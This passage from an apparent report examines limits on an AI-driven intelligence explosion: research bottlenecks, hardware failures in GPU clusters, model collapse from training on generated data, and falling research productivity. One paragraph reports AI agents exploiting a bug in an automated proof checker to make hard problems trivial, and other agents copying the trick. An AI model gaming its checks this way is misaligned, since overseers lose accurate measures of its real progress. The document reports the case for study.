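Mathematics and software depend least on the physical world. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds or hours, and AI systems proved major theorems in 2026 without any laboratory experiments. Ordinary programs are nearly as easy to test.

Many ideas in AI research need a trial training run, and a large run can take months. Unlike the growth of a cell, however, a training run gets shorter when the software improves, so progress can shorten the experiments as well as the thinking. The exception is research that is informative only at the largest scale. Developers would then use the efficiency gains for bigger runs, and experiments would take as long as before. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates left open how much AI research is like this, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence as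 mixed.

Measuring progress may be a further bottleneck. Self-improvement requires a way to tell which changes are improvements, and people cannot easily grade work that surpasses their own. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Success at more open-ended goals, such as making scientific discoveries, is harder to fake but rare, so each round of feedback takes longer.

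None of this puts a fixed ceiling on how far software can improve. A developer does not need to predict next month's weather or the decay of an atom to find a better training method, and can repeat a digital experiment until the noise averages out. Uncertainty could slow a software runaway considerably, and might end it if every useful test required a full-scale training run. It is a much stronger limit on what the software could do next, such as curing diseases or building better chip factories, because that work requires experiments on cells, materials and machines.

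## Wear, failure and repair of machines and software

Runaway growth beyond software would need more and more chips, power stations and factories, all of which would eventually break. The decay objection is that repairs grow along with the stock of machines until they take up all the effort that could have gone into building new ones. *Imperfect Persistence of Metabolically Active Engines*, an online essay, conjectures a "Law of Metabolic Rot", under which a machine wears out sooner the more intensely it uses energy. A rocket engine wears out sooner than a jet engine, which wears out sooner than a car engine, while a rock, which uses no energy, lasts a very long time. If this is right, the machines of a singularity would be especially short-lived because they would use energy so intensely.

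The essay connects this law to the second law of thermodynamics. It excludes external repair to make the comparison fair, so the conjecture is about how long a machine lasts if nobody fixes it. Whether a stock of machines can keep growing, however, depends on the resources needed to repair them.

### What the second law requires

Far more arrangements of an engine's parts leave it broken than working, so random changes usually do damage. However, the second law of thermodynamics does not determine how fast a bearing wears, and it does not make repairs use more resources than the machine produces. An industry is an open system, so it can keep restoring worn parts as long as it has sunlight or fuel.

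Living things have maintained and copied themselves for more than three billion years. A human body replaces its red blood cells about every four months. Individual animals still age and die, but every cell alive today comes from an unbroken line of cell divisions going back to the earliest life. Copying errors have not ended that line, because cells proofread their DNA and natural selection removes many of the harmful mistakes that remain. The gut bacterium *E. coli* copies 4.6 million letters of DNA at each division and makes roughly one error per thousand divisions.

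John von Neumann wanted a logical theory of how organisms locally counter the second law of thermodynamics, according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. He considered copying trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex. He was looking for the minimum complexity a system needs before it can evolve. Life proves that physics allows self-repair and self-copying on a planetary scale, but no factory comes close to matching a bacterium, which makes all its own parts from simple chemicals.

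### When upkeep stops growth

Suppose each machine could build A new machines a year, a share s of that capacity goes into building machines, and a fraction δ (delta) of the stock wears out each year. The stock then grows at a yearly rate of sA − δ, so growth stops only if sA falls to δ. If each machine builds one copy of itself a year and a fifth of the machines wear out, sA is 1, δ is 0.2 and the stock grows by 80% a year. A hundred machines would build 100 and lose 20, and a million would build a million and lose 200,000. Replacing worn-out machines takes a fifth of output at either size.

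Upkeep does set a ceiling when each additional machine produces less than the last, for instance because all of them share a fixed supply of ore or human workers. Suppose that output rises only with the square root of the stock:

| Stock | Built per year, constant returns | Built per year, diminishing returns | Worn out per year | Growth, constant returns | Growth, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
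| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 80% | 30% |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% | 5% |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 80% | 0% |

With diminishing returns, upkeep absorbs everything the stock can build once the stock reaches 25, as predicted in the objection. Economists have used this model since the 1950s, and in it this ceiling depends on technology. If a better design doubles what a given stock can build, the ceiling rises fourfold, to 100, and halving the rate of wear has the same effect. Upkeep therefore ends growth only if technology improves too slowly to keep raising the ceiling, and in a runaway, by definition, technology improves fast.

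The objection could still hold if each machine needed more upkeep as the number of machines grew. That might happen if large systems failed in ways that small ones do not.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A machine with more parts has more parts that can fail. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956, explains how redundancy can compensate. Three identical parts do the same job, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each part fails with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For parts that fail 1% of the time, this is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the failure rate of a single part.

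This assumes that the voter never fails. If it errs with probability ε, the total error is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). No arrangement of this kind can be more reliable than its last component, here the voter. A voter that errs 0.1% of the time raises the error from 0.03% to 0.13%. A voter that errs 1% of the time, as each part does, raises it to 1.03%, slightly worse than using one part and no voter.

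Even imperfect voters can limit the errors that accumulate in a long calculation. If a memory repeatedly copies one bit with a 1% chance of error each time, the bit is right only 57% of the time after 100 copies, hardly better than a coin toss. Voting at every step can, in the ideal case, hold the error at 1.03% indefinitely. But each vote needs three inputs that fail independently, and von Neumann's first method provided them by tripling the whole network at every step. A calculation 160 steps long would have needed about 2 × 10^76 parts. The method also required parts that erred less than 0.73% of the time. If voters err more than one time in six, even the ideal arrangement eventually loses all the information.

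His second method carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines. The signal means yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and no if at most 7% are. After each operation, another stage shuffles the lines and pushes the bundle back toward all active or all inactive. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines fails in about 3% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 fails less than once in a billion. The method works only if the parts err less than about 1.07% of the time.

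Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which was infeasible in 1952. But making the bundles 25% larger, at 17,500 lines, would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. A machine with a thousand times as many parts would therefore need only about 25% more redundancy per part to fail no more often. This is a strong argument against the idea that upkeep must overwhelm large systems.

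*Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, by the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch, recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Von Neumann also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume every part had the same constant, independent chance of error. For example, three copies of a program with the same bug will all give the same wrong answer. Redundancy also has to work continuously, because any information a computer stores will decay unless something actively maintains it (Gács, 1986).

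### Failures in AI training clusters

In a large training run, thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), share one calculation and exchange results every few seconds. A fault in one chip can stop all the others, and faults that are rare in any one part become frequent across the whole cluster. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if every link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still have its first failure within half an hour.

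The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, which it described in 2024. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), but automated recovery kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. The table compares them, counting eight GPUs per server.

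| Cluster | Interruptions per day | Per 1,000 servers per day | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 GPUs (2024) | 7.8 | 3.8 | Over 90% |
| About 32,000 GPUs (2026) | About 9 | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| About 100,000 GPUs, all stopping together (estimate) | 80 | 6.4 | 44% |
| About 100,000 GPUs, in 12 separate groups (estimate) | 80 | 6.4 | 80% |

The failure rate per server fell by about 40% from the first cluster to the second, partly because Meta fixed certain GPU faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Memory then became the leading cause of interruptions.

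The third row comes close to what the decay objection predicts. After a fault, the system has to swap in a spare server, reconnect all the chips and reload the last saved copy of the model. At 100,000 GPUs this takes about ten minutes, and Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If failures rose in proportion to cluster size, a cluster of 180,000 GPUs would fail about every ten minutes. If recovery still took ten minutes, each recovery would end just as the next failure occurred, and training would never advance.

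Meta divided the cluster into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops while the others continue, and the repaired group copies the current state of the model from one of them. This shortens the complete stop from ten minutes to three. Smaller experiments with 256 GPUs found no lasting harm to the model. The 80% in the table is calculated from one short test on 98,000 GPUs, and the failure rate behind it is also uncertain. At the rate measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure only every 50 minutes, and even the old method would be productive 80% of the time. At either failure rate, productive time was limited by stopping every GPU whenever one failed, and a different design raised that limit.

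A damaged chip may keep working but return wrong numbers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors of this general kind caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta has since built a tool that runs the same training on different servers and checks whether the results differ, a method similar to von Neumann's voting.

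Other chips slow down without failing and hold up the rest. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow machines made 59% of large training jobs take about a third longer on average. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL*.

### How long AI chips last

Chips usually still work after a run is interrupted. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investor newsletter, notes that people often derive a 9% annual failure rate from the Llama 3 figures, although most of the memory errors behind those figures need only a restart. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, technicians replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia GPU per year and 0.82% of a newer type. These percentages are rough because they are based on only six replaced cards. Cloud companies have kept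 older GPUs in service for seven to nine years, and Zeoli says chip failure was not why they retired them.

The financial dispute is about how long a chip stays worth running. The investor Michael Burry argues that large technology companies assume too long a life for their chips, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* reports that in 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon shortened its own from six years to five. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal replies that old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right, and makes the case using Meta's fleet in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026).

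Rents for older chips rose in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, Burry attributes the rise to shortages of memory and power. If he is right, the rise doesn't show that the chips are durable. He compares them to the mainframes that leasing companies bought in the 1960s. Those machines kept running for years, as the companies expected, but rents collapsed when IBM brought out a better model.

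Physical wear and loss of value need separate figures in the growth equation. If fewer than 1% of chips fail each year, physical wear barely slows growth. A working life of five years would make δ about 0.2, and a life of three years about 0.33, which still allows growth of 67% a year when sA is 1. When an owner scraps a working chip because a new one does more work for the same electricity, the loss is due to progress rather than wear. If chips stopped improving, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones.

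### Software that ages without wearing out

A program's code does not wear out, and a computer can check that a copy is identical to the original. Software can still deteriorate while it runs, as small errors build up or the program fails to release memory it no longer needs. In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error had put its clock off by a third of a second, which restarting the computer would have corrected. The system looked for an incoming missile in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 soldiers.

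A program can also stop working when the hardware or software it depends on changes. According to Lablup, a team training a model on new Nvidia chips found that a standard programming tool did not yet support the software those chips needed. Another fault made loading the data take more than eight hours. Old hardware also loses support, as when Nvidia dropped its 2017 generation of chips from its main software in August 2025. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, software accounted for 46% of recorded faults and hardware for 41%, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026).

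Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed 487 organizations around 1980 and found that maintenance took about half of programmers' time, though much of that went into adding features rather than fixing faults. The figure is old, but it shows how maintenance can limit a fixed workforce. If ten programmers can each maintain 50,000 lines of code, then once they have written 500,000 lines, maintenance takes all their time and they can write nothing new unless they delete old code.

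If AI does the programming and the number of copies rises with the amount of code, that ceiling disappears, just as it does for machines with constant returns. It would return if code became harder to maintain as it grew, because each change can break something elsewhere. Programmers know this problem well, but they can also rewrite a tangled program, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory. (A model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose information, but that is a fault of the training and does not happen when someone simply copies the model.)

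### Systems that no human maintains

All these records depend on people, who replace broken servers, redesign faulty parts and write the recovery software. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the faults need repair by the vendor. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators had to reset many failed GPUs on Delta by hand. One memory error went on for 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone to it.

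Automation already does part of this work. At Lablup's cluster of 504 GPUs, automatic restarts resumed training in 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% for manual ones, although there were only 12 automatic cases. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took one out of use, so finding a few bad machines solved much of the problem. But software can only work around a broken server, and each one it removes uses up a spare. With 10% spare capacity and permanent losses of 1% a year, a cluster could run for about ten years without new parts. At IBM's rate, without repairs, the spares would run out in two to five months.

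Equipment can fail less often when nobody is near it. Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a container filled with nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The company reported that they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, and suspected that the dry nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. Nobody could replace the servers that failed, so the experiment is better evidence about slowing decay than about repair.

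A runaway would also keep introducing new hardware, which tends to be less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions when developers train models on new types of AI chip. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* recounts that Titan, which had 18,688 GPUs, needed three rounds of rework during nearly seven years of service. If a new generation of chips arrived every few months, human or artificial engineers would have little time to find the faults in each one.

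To do without people, machines would have to make and install their own replacements. Existing industry gives a rough idea of how fast they could multiply. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, it would add 48% to the stock each year. Even with a fifth of the stock wearing out annually, the stock would grow by 28% a year and double in less than three years. This estimate overstates the speed in one way, because the value also came from millions of workers, whom additional machines would have to replace. It also leaves out improvements in technology, which could make the doubling faster.

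The calculation also assumes that the machines can make everything they need. If they could make everything except advanced chips, their number could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, however well they repaired themselves. No existing group of machines can mine materials, make chips and repair its factories without people. The failure records can show how much repair such an industry would need, but not whether machines could do all of it.

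## Experiments on AI trained on its own output

A model trained on an older model's text learns imperfectly from only a sample of what the older one could write, then produces the training text for its own successor. This is the basis of another decay objection, that self-improving AI loses information even if its hardware never wears out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the process as a fall in the Shannon entropy of the training data. They draw on von Neumann's idea of a minimum complexity for evolution. Machines below that threshold can build only simpler ones, while above it the process can become "explosive". They suspect that today's language models are below an equivalent threshold, because the models lack an adequate description of their own workings that they could simulate and modify.

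No law requires Shannon entropy to fall, so the objection depends on how particular training loops behave.

### The original experiments

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when successive models learn from earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the results.

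The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When later generations saw none of the original training text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28, or roughly half a bit of extra uncertainty per token. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

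The sample texts look worse than the numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph about architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalizing repetition, but this made the models worse, about doubling their perplexity. Over the generations, the models' output narrowed toward text to which the original model assigned high probability, but it also included new errors that the original model would never have produced.

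The model's perplexity was 115 before it saw any of the articles, so at 28 the later generations had still kept most of what the first had learned. Every generation also wrote its text as continuations of real passages, so real text still influenced the next generation's training data.

### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error: each generation learns from a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. The first would cause collapse even without the other two.

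In a simple model, each generation draws N independent samples from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. Diversity is the chance that two random draws from a generation differ. Two draws from the new generation come from the same sample, and so are identical, with probability 1/N. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old generation. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. It halves in about 69 generations with 100 samples, and in about 693,000 with a million.

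Rare cases disappear much sooner. An item that makes up one part in N of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from the next N samples, and once it is gone, the loop cannot bring it back. If the loop continues long enough, only one item remains. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share of the data.

However, sampling explains very little of the damage in the Wikipedia experiment. The articles contain about 2.1 million tokens, or 33,000 blocks of 64 tokens. Even if each block counts as only one sample, nine generations of sampling would remove less than 0.03% of the diversity. A more likely cause is beam search, the method Shumailov and colleagues used to generate text. It compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so it discards unusual wording at every step. Developers can choose a different method, so this part of the decay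 is an engineering problem.

### Keeping the real data

In the experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, whereas new text on the internet mostly adds to what is already there. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases by training small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models generated a new collection of the same size. Test error rose for every model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the original stories and those from all earlier generations.

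The models trained on accumulating data also had more of it, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the synthetic data grew just as fast but the original stories were left out. Those models still deteriorated, though more slowly. Error also rose faster when the models chose their most likely words more often, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

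GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories in this experiment. These stories protected the later models by serving as a fixed reference, even though no human had written them.

Models of molecules gave similar results over eight rounds. Models of faces did slightly worse, because their error rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer in details such as glasses.

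Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation keeps the error bounded in a simple case, fitting a linear formula to noisy data. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the total is n times the first generation's. With accumulation, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise has 1/i of the effect and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first generation's error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's, and the values in its middle column are approximate.

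| Generation | Synthetic data replace the old | Larger and larger synthetic sets replace the old | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By generation 100, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error has almost stopped growing. The hundredth model is still worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. Avoiding collapse is therefore much easier than achieving the improvement that an intelligence explosion requires.

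The other common remedy is to add fresh real data in every round, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when each model trains only on the previous model's output, but finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that even a tiny share of synthetic data can cause collapse. These findings are compatible because "collapse" has different meanings. In the result that Zhang and colleagues cite, a model has collapsed if more training data no longer improves it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed only if its error grows without limit. They also found that researchers use the term for at least four different phenomena.

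### How much outside correction is enough

Grounding is correction from outside a model's own output, such as fresh data, experiments or a proof checker. Suppose that it makes up a share α (alpha) of what a model learns from in each generation. If the correction is accurate and training adds no new mistakes, a fraction 1 − α of the error survives each generation. The fraction of the starting error left after many generations is the product

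(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

The table shows what remains for a constant α and for two sequences in which α tends to zero.

| Generations | α always 1/10 | α = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | α = 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

With α = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … cancels to 1/(n + 1) after n generations, so the error approaches zero even though the share of correction does too. With α = 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, correction fades too quickly and half of the error remains forever. Whether the error disappears depends on whether the shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first sequence. In the second, they add up to only about 0.64.

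Real training does add mistakes. If each generation adds a random error of the same typical size, a constant α of 1/10 keeps the total variance at about five times what one generation adds. If α instead shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the variance grows without limit, at about a third of the rate without correction. It stays bounded only if the new errors also shrink, for instance because each generation learns from more samples than the last.

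According to a stronger version of the decay argument, self-improving AI can never produce a singularity. The reasoning is that a runaway AI must eventually manage without people, so α tends to zero and the model drifts away from reality. The arithmetic does not support so general a conclusion, because the effect of a falling α depends on how fast it falls and how large the new errors are. More importantly, an AI working without people can still get outside correction by running programs, measuring chemicals or submitting proofs to a checker. A more capable AI might get more correction this way than AI now gets from people.

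The argument does support the narrower claim that copying one's own output is not improvement without an independent test. Suppose 64 equally plausible rules fit everything an AI has observed. If the AI picks one and keeps recording its predictions as observations, the rule will fit the growing record perfectly but still have only a 1 in 64 chance of being right. If the AI instead makes real observations, each chosen to rule out half of the remaining rules, it will identify the correct one after six observations.

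### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory, called the data-processing inequality, seems to support the stronger version. If a model learns about the world only through a set of data, then

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; data)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of the data can increase what they reveal about the world.

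For example, if a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the best estimate of its bias is 60%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. Simulating a million tosses of a 60% coin would produce an estimate that looks accurate to a twentieth of a point, but it would add no information about the actual coin, whose bias might still be 55%. Training a model on its own output as if that output were evidence repeats this mistake.

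Tossing the real coin another 10,000 times would reduce the standard error to about half a percentage point. This doesn't violate the inequality, which limits what a model can learn from a fixed set of observations. The new tosses add to that set, as do the experiments an AI performs.

Proof checkers require a different explanation, since a checker makes no observations. A theorem follows from its axioms, so in information-theoretic terms it adds nothing to them. But mutual information does not measure the work needed to reach a conclusion. The product of two 300-digit primes completely determines those primes, yet finding them may be extremely hard, while a computer can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. A machine that finds the primes has learned something useful without receiving any information beyond the product itself. AlphaZero could learn from its own games for a similar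 reason, since the rules determined who had won.

### Self-improvement methods and their tests

Methods that developers call self-improvement usually include some outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and defines them as working without continuous human supervision, though a system may still use separate teacher models, verifiers or automated graders. The survey divides the self-improvement loop into five parts: acquiring data, selecting the best of it, updating the model, refining answers while the model is in use, and evaluating the results.

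Even the parts that a model runs itself often depend on outside material. One method in the survey uses a model to choose which web pages to download, so the text still comes from the web. It reached more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after visiting 21% of the pages.

Some methods use no outside test. A model can answer the same question many times, take the most common answer as correct and train on it. Yang and colleagues report that this can raise a model above the accuracy of its own majority vote, which seems to contradict the narrower thesis. One explanation is that a model's many answers carry more information than a single answer does. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of 101 attempts will then be right about 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40%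 of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and training on it will make the error nearly permanent. Training on the majority answer makes a model more consistent, which improves its accuracy only on questions it already gets right more often than wrong.

On hard problems, the correct answer may appear only once in a thousand attempts. Yang and colleagues note that voting has diminishing returns on such problems because it cannot pick out rare correct answers, while a search guided by a verifier can. Zhang and colleagues write that models revising their own work tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision often makes their reasoning worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code, keeps or discards changes according to benchmarks that people designed.

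The test also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 1% of incorrect ones. If 10% of a model's solutions are correct, about 92% of the accepted ones will be correct, which makes them good training data. If only one solution in a thousand is correct, about 9% of the accepted ones will be correct. A test that works well on today's problems may therefore fail on problems far beyond the model's present ability, which matter most for a runaway.

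A system that improves against a fixed benchmark for long enough may also simply learn the questions. Yang and colleagues describe replacements that draw new questions from recent news, scientific papers and software. In one, models predict future events, so nobody can leak the answers in advance.

### Entropy reservoirs

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) offers a single explanation for many known remedies. An entropy reservoir is any varied source that developers mix into each round of training, such as real data, human feedback, a teacher model or web searches. Chen argues that without a reservoir, entropy contracts toward a limit set by the sample size. For 1,000 samples the limit is about 10 bits, the entropy of 1,000 equally likely items. In Chen's account, adding a reservoir keeps entropy from falling below a floor. If the reservoir has 15 bits of entropy and makes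 up a tenth of the mixture, the floor is 1.5 bits, minus an allowance for training error.

The floor on entropy exists because a mixture has at least the weighted average entropy of its parts. Chen's formula for the rate of decay assumes a fixed limit on how sharply the slope of the entropy function can change. Shannon entropy has no such limit near zero probability, so the formula is unreliable for rare cases, which are the first to disappear.

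Chen also tested the idea on distilgpt2, a small language model. Without a reservoir, the number of different word sequences fell exponentially. A reservoir prevented this decline. In another test, the model trained without real data and chose its words partly at random. Its text stayed varied, but its perplexity on real text rose greatly. Mixing in 10% real data kept the text varied and the perplexity low.

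Entropy therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because a model's output can stay varied while becoming less accurate. Chen counts uniform random noise as a valid reservoir. Noise would prevent repetition but would not correct mistakes, so a reservoir must be accurate as well as varied for the model to improve.

### Diversity across models

The variety might also come from other models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled everything the copies wrote, shuffled it and divided it among them again. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, since it had all the data, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly, because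 each member had little to learn from, but improved over time.

Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text also helped, but less than adding models did. When Hodel and West used a larger model with 350 million parameters, collapse became worse for one or two models, and the advantage of using more models grew.

Different models can correct one another's mistakes, but not a mistake they all share. The copies in this experiment began as the same model and differed only in their later training. Commercial models come from different companies but learn from much of the same internet, so they may also share some mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile, and says the standard remedy is to keep using human data.

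*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that when successive generations of a simple kind of neural network learn from one another, their data can become well structured instead of degrading. Human languages may have become regular in a similar way, as children learned them from one another. However, greater regularity does not make a model more accurate, and the result has not yet been extended to the more complicated networks used in practice.

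### From laboratory loops to frontier training

The most advanced AI models are much larger than these laboratory models. Hodel and West estimate that the leading models have around a trillion parameters or more, roughly 10,000 times as many as OPT-125m, and that their training data is about a million times the size of the Wikipedia set. A larger sample loses rare cases more slowly. But the comparison between 125 million and 350 million parameters suggests that larger models might be more vulnerable to their own errors, although results from two small models are weak evidence for how a trillion-parameter model would behave.

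The more important difference is in method. In the classic experiments, each generation learned from the unfiltered output of the last, whereas companies keep their old human data, buy or collect more, and discard much of what their models generate. Companies also use synthetic text on a large scale. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on a tool for making such data, lists a project with the subtitle "Generating trillions of the finest tokens". But much synthetic text is rewritten web pages, so its content still comes from outside the model. When developers train models on mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that pass a test instead of having the model imitate all its earlier answers.

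AI models have kept improving as developers have used more synthetic data, which is evidence against the idea that any use of it leads to collapse. It doesn't show that the models would have improved in a closed loop, because nobody has trained several generations of frontier models without outside data or tests. The laboratory results are most relevant to text that developers collect from the web without knowing which parts a model wrote. They are much less relevant to an AI system that does research and tests its ideas, if the tests stay reliable as the ideas get harder to judge.

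## Human research effort and its falling returns

Finding improvements takes more research effort than it used to in almost every field economists have measured. Their statistics span decades of real research, which laboratory experiments on AI cannot. But people did nearly all of that research, so the figures are only indirect evidence about research done by machines.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

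The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the best-known figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, divided by the research effort behind it. To measure effort, they divide research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth.

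Computer chips are the clearest case of falling returns to research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Over 21.5 doublings, that is about 14% more research for each doubling than for the one before.

The table gives Bloom's results for four areas. The figure for new drugs comes from an older study, which Thorstad cites in his argument against the singularity hypothesis.

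| Field | Result measured | Change in research productivity | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | Down 18-fold | Researchers also worked on cost, power use and other goals |
| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Down about 5% a year | Some research only keeps yields from falling as pests adapt |
| Medicine | Years of life saved from cancer and heart disease | Down at a similar rate | Smoking and diet also affect deaths |
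| New drugs, 1950s–2000s | US approvals per billion dollars of research | Down more than 40-fold | Approval rules became stricter, and new drugs must beat good old ones |
| US economy since the 1930s | Growth in productivity | Down 41-fold | Productivity statistics miss many improvements in quality |

In the whole US economy, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. This figure covers old and new fields alike, so the decline occurred even though researchers could leave exhausted fields for new ones.

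A more serious objection is that productivity may rise by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, as the economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022). If so, percentage growth falls as productivity rises, even if ideas are no harder to find. This would explain only part of the decline in growth per researcher. US productivity has grown perhaps fourfold since the 1930s, so the absolute gain per researcher has still fallen about tenfold.

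Chip research shows falling returns when progress is measured in percentage growth, but rising returns when it is measured in transistors added. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. Percentage growth is still the better measure for judging a runaway, which depends on whether each doubling of ability brings the next one sooner.

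### The burden of knowledge

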